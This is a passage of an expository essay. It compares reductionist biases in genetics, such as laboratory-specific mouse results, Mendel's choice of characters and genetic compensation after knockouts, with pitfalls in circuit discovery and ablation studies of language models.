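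Differences of this kind threaten a conclusion about genes only if laboratories affect some strains' scores more than others, so that the strains' norms of reaction are not parallel. In at least some tests they were not parallel, and the size of a genetic difference depended on where it was measured. The interaction between strain and laboratory had an effect size of 0.21 for the number of times a mouse entered the arms of the plus maze, 0.086 for the response to cocaine, and 0.071 for body weight.

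Crabbe and colleagues concluded that an experiment on a mutant may produce results peculiar to one laboratory. For example, if researchers find that disabling a gene makes mice explore less, they will naturally describe this as an effect of the gene, but disabling it may have that effect only under the conditions in their laboratory.

Behavioural genetics could still detect real genetic effects. *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity* notes that genotype was highly significant for all the behaviours and accounted for 30–80% of the variability, and that the experiment confirmed several already documented strain differences. Strain differences that large will usually appear in another laboratory too. The results are more worrying for small effects, which are often what one expects from disabling a single gene.

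The experiment also illustrates focused observation. The three laboratories had matched every condition they thought of and could match, so the remaining differences probably came from something they had not thought to record. Crabbe similarly says in the National Research Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004) that genes and environment can interact even when nobody can identify the environmental factor responsible.

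### Varying the conditions on purpose

Laboratories that cannot make their conditions identical could instead vary them on purpose and keep only the results that hold across the variation. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* describes an experiment on two common strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, in several European laboratories, which compared a standardized design with one that deliberately introduced variation within each laboratory.

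The strains differed strongly in all five behavioural tests, but for some measures even the direction of the difference depended on the laboratory. DBA/2 mice stretched forward to investigate the maze more often than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and less often in Munich, while the strains did not differ in Muenster, Zürich and Utrecht. DBA/2 mice also explored a new object for much longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich. For most measures, only the size of the strain difference depended on the laboratory.

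Adding variation within a laboratory did not remove that laboratory's influence. The Giessen result for stretching was about equally strong in both designs, and the reversed result for the new object in Zürich came from the varied design. The researchers evidently did not vary, within each laboratory, whatever differed between Giessen and the others.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why more mice in one laboratory are a poor substitute for more laboratories. Suppose that the true difference between two strains varies from one laboratory to another with a standard deviation of 6, and that individual mice of a strain vary within a laboratory with a standard deviation of 10. With 150 mice per strain spread evenly over k laboratories, the standard error of the estimated average difference is

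√(6²/k + 2 × 10²/150)

| | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, as it would calculate it from its own mice | 1.2 |
| One laboratory, including differences between laboratories | 6.1 |
| Three laboratories, including differences between laboratories | 3.7 |

The single laboratory's estimate of its error is about five times too small, and stricter standardization makes the underestimate worse. If standardization halves the variation among mice, from 10 to 5, the laboratory's estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.6, but its real error about mice in general falls only from 6.1 to 6.0.

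### Mendel's choice of characters

Researchers can also avoid environmental variation by studying things that do not respond to it. According to Wimsatt, Mendel did this when he kept 7 relatively constant pea characters out of 22. Mendel probably also preferred characters in which one form is completely dominant, since a hybrid that looks intermediate is easy to misclassify. William Bateson later called dominance a law, although Mendel had recognised exceptions.

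A simple example shows the kind of trait that this choice may have excluded. Suppose that a flower is coloured only if the plant has at least one working allele of each of two independent genes. When plants with one working and one broken allele of each gene are crossed, three-quarters of the offspring have a working allele of the first gene and three-quarters have one of the second, so

3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16

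of them have coloured flowers. That is about 56%, and not the 75% that Mendel found for characters controlled by a single gene. Anyone who tried to explain the result with one factor would have failed.

Mendel's choice of simple characters seems reasonable, because it let him discover that factors exist, and geneticists could study complicated characters afterwards.

### Prompts as surroundings

A circuit's surroundings include the researcher's prompts, which usually come from a few templates. Filling one template with 1,000 combinations of names tests many names but only one sentence structure, much as an experiment on 1,000 mice in one laboratory tests many mice but only one laboratory environment.

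In the usual method, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers then score each edge (a connection between two components) by its effect on the model's answer to each prompt. They average each edge's scores across all the prompts and keep the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reproduce enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. This procedure can only return one circuit, and it has no step for checking whether the model handled all the prompts in the same way.

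Rai and colleagues deliberately gave the method a set of prompts that the model does not handle in the same way. Half were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half tested entity binding, which means keeping track of what belongs with what. A prompt might say that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then ask what box D contains. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each containing 5% of the model's edges, and measured their faithfulness on both tasks:

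| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect that the circuit covered two mechanisms.

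Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The method had combined parts of both circuits rather than finding a third mechanism that does both jobs. The same was true of the other mixtures, models and scoring methods that Rai and colleagues tried, where 88–99% of the mixed circuit's edges came from the single-task circuits.

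### What averaging hides

Suppose that a model has four important edges. Half the prompts rely on edge A, 45% rely on edge B, and 5% rely on edge C. Edge D contributes a little on every prompt.

| Edge | Score where it matters | Share of prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | 1.0 | 45% | 0.45 |
| C | 1.0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| D | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |

A circuit with room for two edges will contain A and B. It works on 95% of the prompts, easily passing an 80% threshold, and fails completely on the other 5%. Each prompt it works on needs only one of the two edges. No prompt uses both, so anyone trying to explain how A and B work together would be studying an interaction that never happens. Even a circuit with room for three edges would include D, which isn't essential to any prompt, and leave out C, which is essential to some.

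Scores can also cancel out. If an edge pushes towards the right answer in half the prompts and equally strongly against it in the other half, its average score is zero and the method discards it, however large its effect on each prompt.

Averaging scores across prompts is a form of abstractive reification, because it discards which prompt each score came from. That information is easy to keep. Rai and colleagues sorted prompts into groups with similar scores before averaging, then looked for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly. Within a single task, it worked in the clearest cases, but in the others the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

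### Variants of one task

Researchers could easily mix two versions of the same task by accident, though not tasks as different as addition and boxes and keys, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. Some made the task more complex by adding a third person to the sentences about Mary and John, and others replaced names with single letters. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than chance differences in the test prompts could explain.

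| Task | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit did not explain the other version of its own task. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. The proportions differ so much between tasks that we can infer little from the overall figure about an untested task.

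The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. In Llama, for instance, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three.

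The entity-binding results show why local tests mislead. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions got farther apart, so a researcher who tested only neighbouring positions would have concluded that the circuit was reasonably general.

### Circuits that change with the template

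Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about a task and compared the circuits' edges using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia 160M, and for two other tasks. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

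They then tested a model trained with most of its weights set to zero, which is supposed to produce smaller and cleaner circuits. This training increased the overlap between templates, but in one of the comparisons the overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the model may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

Most of this evidence concerns which edges the circuits contain, and it doesn't show that a circuit from one group of templates fails on the other. Wu and colleagues report one such failure, though a single case doesn't establish how common these failures are. When they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, the model shifted towards singular ones.

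They also warn against reading too much into a bad score on a single prompt. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so it can be very large when the full model's effect is tiny. If the full model shifts the answer by 0.01 and the circuit shifts it by 0.21, the score is 21, even though the effects differ by only 0.2. If the effects are 1 and 1.2, the same difference gives a reasonable score of 1.2. Some of the variation between prompts therefore comes from the formula rather than the circuit.

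### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits that look different can still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model has to produce D. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. They used three fresh sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models of different sizes, which gave them 75 circuits.

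The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. Most of the difference between bands therefore appears even when the researchers repeat the search with new words from the same band, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model treats rare and common words differently.

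Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges found only in one band's circuit mattered by adding them to the edges that all five conditions shared. If the added edges specialized in rare words, for example, they should improve accuracy on rare words and do little for common ones. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, which worked about as well as swapping them within a band in all five models.

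A negative result like this is informative only if the tests could have produced a positive one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two solutions. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy an answer from the text or ignore the text and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both solutions. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that using the table relied on MLP blocks.

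The same tests now detected a real difference. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control is strong because the researchers knew the right answer before they looked for circuits. But they built the two mechanisms to be easy to separate, and the tests might miss a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text.

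In their results for the largest model, the edges shared by all five conditions recovered just 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, while those shared by at least three recovered nearly all of it. The model apparently has several interchangeable routes and each search finds a different selection of them, so keeping only the edges shared by all five conditions discards edges that a working circuit needs unless it has substitutes for them.

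They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on its surroundings inside the model. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, including connections that the search did not select. For the connections shared by all five conditions, keeping these extra ones raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. The selected connections alone reached only 0.12 in the largest model, so nearly all of the apparent success there came from connections outside the circuit. The test is fair if the claim is only that certain components matter, but it greatly overstates the contribution of the selected connections.

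### An agreement circuit that mostly holds

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B that consists of just 18 neurons and one attention head. They found it using prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb that comes next. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

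They measured the circuit's importance in two ways, both based on the gap G between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verb. On the original template, G was 3.48. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was

(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with the subject switched from singular to plural, or the reverse. Switching the subject itself would move G from 3.48 to −3.48. Replacing only the circuit's activations moved it to −2.29, 83% of the way.

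| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues also changed the templates in other ways and used new nouns and verbs. The circuit held up under most of these changes but failed when they appended an adverb. The results on the 80 Wikipedia sentences are the most reassuring, because nobody wrote those sentences for the experiment.

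The result still concerns one model, and the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand. Their measure of sufficiency is also easier to satisfy than faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running, so a circuit can control the choice of verb even if it can't produce the verb alone.

### What would reconcile the findings

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of a copying task unchanged, but adding a third person to a sentence, or asking about the eighth object instead of the first, may require different steps. The results agree where the tasks are similar. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task is also a copying task, and its circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs.

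The two groups also judged transfer by different standards. Bayat Makou and colleagues stress that circuits transfer broadly, but in their largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands of words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted that as transfer in one direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' pairs, since they gave all their circuits the same share of the edges, though some variants may need a larger share than others.

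The sharpest conflict is over subject–verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates and Yao and colleagues found one small circuit that works on several. They studied different models, which might be the whole explanation. But both could also be right about the same model. Suppose that two circuits of 800 edges each pass through the same attention head and share the 20 edges around it. Their Jaccard index would be

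20 / (800 + 800 − 20) = 0.013

That is almost zero, although the shared edges might carry most of the information about the subject.

To settle this, someone would have to run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts, and repeat the search several times within each group to see how much the circuits vary when the group stays the same. If Wu and colleagues' circuits transferred, the difference between them would be like the difference between Bayat Makou and colleagues' frequency bands. If they didn't transfer, the model would really be using different mechanisms. Overlap alone is a poor guide to how well circuits transfer. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

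### Which of the five biases recur

Environmental control meets the test. A geneticist who worked only in Giessen would have credited the DBA/2 strain with a tendency that reverses in Munich. A researcher who looked for an entity-binding circuit using only questions about the first object would have credited it with a task it mostly can't do when the question is about the eighth. In both cases, varying the surroundings exposed the error of giving the part too much credit. The circuit example counts whether the model has one mechanism or two, because the circuit fails either way.

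The error also occurs in circuits that were not built to demonstrate it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who showed that Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification can fail systematically on harmless inputs. However, the copying circuits and the agreement circuit mostly held up when their surroundings changed, which is evidence against the bias in those cases. Holding the prompts constant is a risk, and whether it does any harm seems to depend heavily on the task.

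The evidence for locality of testing is weaker. The entity-binding circuits are a clear example of the error in a language model, but the mouse experiments don't provide a separate example in genetics, because even the most varied of them took place in laboratories.

The circuit that combined arithmetic with entity binding is a clear example of abstractive reification. For genetics, Wimsatt cites only Raff's observation about two fields with different interests, not an experiment that exposed a mistake. Keeping only the edges common to all conditions doesn't count as an example either, because it makes the circuit look less capable than it is.

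The behavioural regularity bias is plausible in both sciences but has not been established in either. Wimsatt offers his account of Mendel only as a suspicion. Circuit researchers openly restrict themselves to tasks that a model performs reliably, and Rai and colleagues say that circuits are only meaningful for such behaviour. Results from Bayat Makou and colleagues' smallest model suggest what this restriction can miss. Its accuracy rose from 30% on the rarest words to 67% on the most common, while the larger models scored at least 93% in every frequency band. Excluding it as unreliable would have removed the only model whose accuracy clearly depended on word frequency. But this is only one model, and its poor performance makes its circuits hard to interpret.

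Focused observation is probably less of a problem in research on language models than in research on mice, because researchers who average over prompts usually still have the prompts and can later sort them by the differences they ignored. Researchers can no longer examine the three mouse laboratories as they were in 1999 to find out what differed between them.

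## Inferring a part's function from what fails without it

Knocking out a gene or ablating an attention head shows how a system behaves without that part, but researchers usually want to know what the part does when it is there. Wimsatt's catalogue includes three mistakes that people make when they infer the part's function from that behavior.

Deficit reification (bias 14) is the assumption that a part's function is to produce whatever the system fails to do without it. An engine missing a spark plug sputters, so someone who reasoned this way would call the plug a "sputter suppressor", in Wimsatt's phrase, instead of a device for igniting fuel. Researchers can make the same mistake when they stimulate a part and assume that its function is to produce whatever the system then does.

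One-to-one mapping (bias 15) is the assumption that each part has one function and each function belongs to one part. A researcher who assumes this may stop looking after finding one function of a part, or may attribute a function to one part when several share it. The other parts are easy to overlook because they are present in every trial.

Bias 16 is ignoring how the intervention affected the system. For example, biologists who mark wild animals to count them may make those animals less fit.

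### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A part is necessary for a task if the system does worse at the task without it. It is sufficient if it can do the task, or control the result, by itself. It is specific if removing it harms this task more than it harms others. A computer's power supply is necessary for running a spreadsheet but not specific to it, because nothing else runs without power either. If either of two lamps can light a room, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who tested each lamp by removing only that one would conclude that neither lights the room.

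A part can be necessary for one behavior and not for others, yet not have the function that its removal suggests. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and Atari's game console. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more were needed for only one or two of the games.

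If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games tested. It is still part of a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use, so its function is not to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording thought their results were unlikely to generalize to other games. They suggested that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation at every step, because each game uses many operations at once.

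### Morgan's warning

Geneticists often name genes after what goes wrong when they don't work. The *white* gene, for example, normally helps make a fly's eyes red, but is named for the white eyes of flies that lack a working copy. Morgan saw early on that this could mislead people. In a 1916 passage that Wimsatt quotes, he insisted that calling a trait the product of a factor (a gene) means "no more than that it is the most conspicuous effect of the factor". One factor may visibly affect several parts of the body, so Morgan saw no reason to expect a particular chromosome to be responsible for a particular region of the body.

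Morgan was partly wrong about regions, because biologists later found that the order of the *HOX* genes along a chromosome corresponds to the order of the body parts they affect. But Wimsatt notes that nobody has overturned Morgan's main warning that one gene can affect many characters and one character can depend on many genes.

### Knockouts that change nothing

A knockout permanently disables a gene in an organism's DNA, but sometimes the organism seems fine without the gene. Mice that lack *Rpl22*, a gene for one of the proteins in ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in a cell), still make proteins normally. According to the review *Genetic compensation*, this is because a closely related gene, *Rpl22l1*, becomes more active and substitutes for *Rpl22*. This happens because the RPL22 protein, which normally suppresses *Rpl22l1*, is missing.

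Biologists call this genetic compensation. *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* traces the first evidence to 1932, when researchers reported that male fruit flies make up for having only one X chromosome by using its genes more. Compensation may also explain why some people carry harmful mutations without becoming ill.

Researchers can detect compensation by comparing a knockout with a knockdown, which leaves the gene intact but blocks or destroys the RNA copies the cell uses to make the protein. In zebrafish, they often knock genes down with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that bind to the RNA.

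*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* describes such a comparison for *actc1b*, which encodes a muscle protein. Knocking the gene down damaged the fish's muscles, but mutants without a working copy did not have this damage. In the mutants, a related gene, *actc1a*, had become more active. Skeletal muscle normally turns *actc1a* down after the early embryo stage, and the researchers found that turning it up was enough to make up for the missing protein. Someone who studied only the mutants could have concluded that muscle doesn't need *actc1b*.

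*Genotype to Phenotype* describes a similar discrepancy for *pxr*, a gene whose protein switches on another gene, *cyp3a65*, in response to certain chemicals. Knocking down *pxr* in zebrafish abolished this response, but two mutant lines kept it. In mice, however, knocking out *pxr* abolished the corresponding response, so one species may compensate for a missing gene when another does not.

The comparison also helps identify the cause. If a related gene becomes more active after both a knockout and a knockdown, the loss of the protein probably triggers the change, as with a broken feedback loop. If the gene becomes more active only after a knockout, the trigger must come earlier, perhaps from the damaged DNA or the faulty RNA made from it.

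But a knockdown can also cause harm unrelated to the target gene, because its molecules may interfere with other genes. When a knockdown harms an animal and a knockout does not, either the mutant is compensating or the knockdown has side effects. Researchers had attributed one such discrepancy in zebrafish to side effects until Rossi and colleagues showed in 2015 that compensation was the cause.

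In fruit flies, the opposite seems to have been true. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that knocking down the gene *pkm* stopped flies from developing, although flies without a working *pkm* developed normally. The researchers therefore knocked down *pkm* in flies that already lacked it. The knockdown should not harm these mutants if they compensate for the missing gene, but it should still harm them if the harm comes from side effects. The researchers concluded that side effects may explain the arrested development. Without the mutants, the knockdown would have suggested that flies need *pkm* to develop.

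### Circuits tested on other tasks

Circuit researchers usually show that a circuit is necessary by ablating it and measuring the drop in performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples of a task, and whether they are specific to their task.

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. In each model they looked for circuits made of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and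 350,208 MLP neurons.

Patching components separately would require one model run per component, so they used two faster approximations. Both compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and multiply the change in a unit's activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in that activation. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) calculates the gradient by modified rules.

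For each task, Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 prompts. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the prompts, and reuse as the average share of a prompt's selected units that belong to the circuit.

They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of components may damage a model, so they compared the result with the removal of a random set, of the same size and mix of types, from outside the circuit. Their measure of necessity is

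(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the model scores 90% intact, 72% without the random set and 27% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 27) / 90 = 0.5.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task lost without its own circuit minus the accuracy it lost, on average, without one of the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
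|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur across examples, but removing a task's own circuit harms that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit does, so we learn little from a component circuit about how the model does one task in particular. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than others, but very few of its neurons recur from one example to the next, so the circuit leaves out most of what the model uses on any given prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar differences in harm.

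The lack of specificity is less surprising given what the component circuits contain. Under EAP-IG, the top 10% of components for addition includes, on average, nearly 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing almost every MLP block would probably ruin any task. Such a circuit also leaves too few MLP blocks outside it for a random set to match it, so the necessity score of 0.56 may be too high. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the random sets. RelP's component circuits scored only 0.11 for necessity, meaning that removing them did little more harm than removing random sets.

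Circuits for different tasks were also surprisingly similar. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task averaged only 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Li and Subramani tested whether components that belong to only one task's circuit are specific to that task. They used a stricter definition of a circuit, which included only components selected on all 1,000 prompts. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the components that both circuits shared and those found in only one. Only addition had exclusive components that were clearly specific to it. Ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks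 about as much as that task, or more.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whatever words matter for the task. These look like general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani point out that this reuse need not be a defect, because a model that applies the same operations to many tasks may generalize better.

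Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. They took this as evidence that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared components may be ones that every task needs. Their study did not retest the earlier pair of tasks, which are alike.

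Sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and needed about a tenth as many units. They were also somewhat more consistent, with a mean reuse of 17.3% compared with 9.4%. For indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt.

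The results may not extend to larger models or to tasks with several steps or longer answers. Specificity also depends on the choice of the six tasks, as it did on the choice of the three games for the microprocessor. A neuron circuit that seems specific to addition could be just as important for subtraction.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little began to supply the name, an effect researchers call self-repair.

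McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers compensated for a missing layer's output in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with one from another prompt and later layers are free to react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also need the missing output.

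When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the logit had lost. If an attention layer adds 2 to the logit, ablating it would then lower the logit by only 0.6, so a researcher who relied on ablation would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's logit but lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate in this way because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout.

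Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several model families while the models processed ordinary text. They again found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping.

Normalization is one reason this can happen. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number before calculating the logits, which scales up the contributions of the remaining components. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the remaining contributions by 6%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.06 = 10.07, so removing the head raises the logit even though the head was contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization might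 account for 30% of self-repair and doubted that any single mechanism could explain the rest.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single mechanism explains most of the apparent compensation after an ablation. In their view, the components that seem to take over were already working against the removed part, and the ablation merely releases them. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the right verdict.

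Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal activation, at λ = −1 they have the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution E usually followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. In the normal model, E = 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit opposes the right verdict. Without the signal, E = 1, so the unit supports it. Someone who compared only these two cases would think a backup had switched on, but the unit follows the same rule in both.

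Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, which would not have happened if a component had switched on suddenly. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

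Other work supports the idea that parts of a model oppose each other in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even in ordinary runs with nothing ablated.

The single explanation is still too strong. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question with a one-word answer, and they chose units whose outputs visibly concerned truth or falsity. They found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect, but that figure may not apply to deleting a head, because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink the residual stream in the same way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads from Pythia 410M one by one. Backup heads contributed more as more heads were removed, and the heads that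 suppress repeated words gradually stopped doing so, which fits released opposition. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so whatever those backup heads respond to must reach them at least partly by other routes.

The mice without *Rpl22* are a close biological parallel. In both cases, removing a part released a substitute that the part had been suppressing. Compensation triggered by damaged DNA or faulty RNA has no counterpart here, because an ablation leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

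### Effects that the intervention creates

Ahmad and colleagues also show why setting an activation to zero may not remove a signal. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint, 2, favours neither. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it past the value for false statements, so later layers receive a stronger signal of falsehood than a false statement normally produces. On the scale above, this is λ = −2. If the two activations were 11 and 9, zero would be λ = −10. Researchers who zero-ablate a neuron therefore disturb it by an amount they haven't chosen and may not know.

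Patching from a real input can also produce states that never occur naturally, though it seems safer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a chosen direction in activation space can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, even though it looks as if the patch changed a feature.

For example, suppose that a layer's activation is (1, 0) on prompts of type A and (−1, 0) on prompts of type B. The later layers ignore the first number and respond only to the second, which is always 0 in normal operation. The model distinguishes A from B by some other route. A researcher runs the model on an A prompt and patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), replacing that component of the activation with its value from a B prompt. This adds (−1, −1) to the activation and turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Because the second number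 is no longer 0, the later layers respond, and the model may give the answer for B. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal direction represents the difference between A and B, even though the later layers ignore the first number and the second is normally the same for both types.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition also counts some intuitively good explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their method. Their reply casts doubt on how often such cases arise, but it does not refute the example above.

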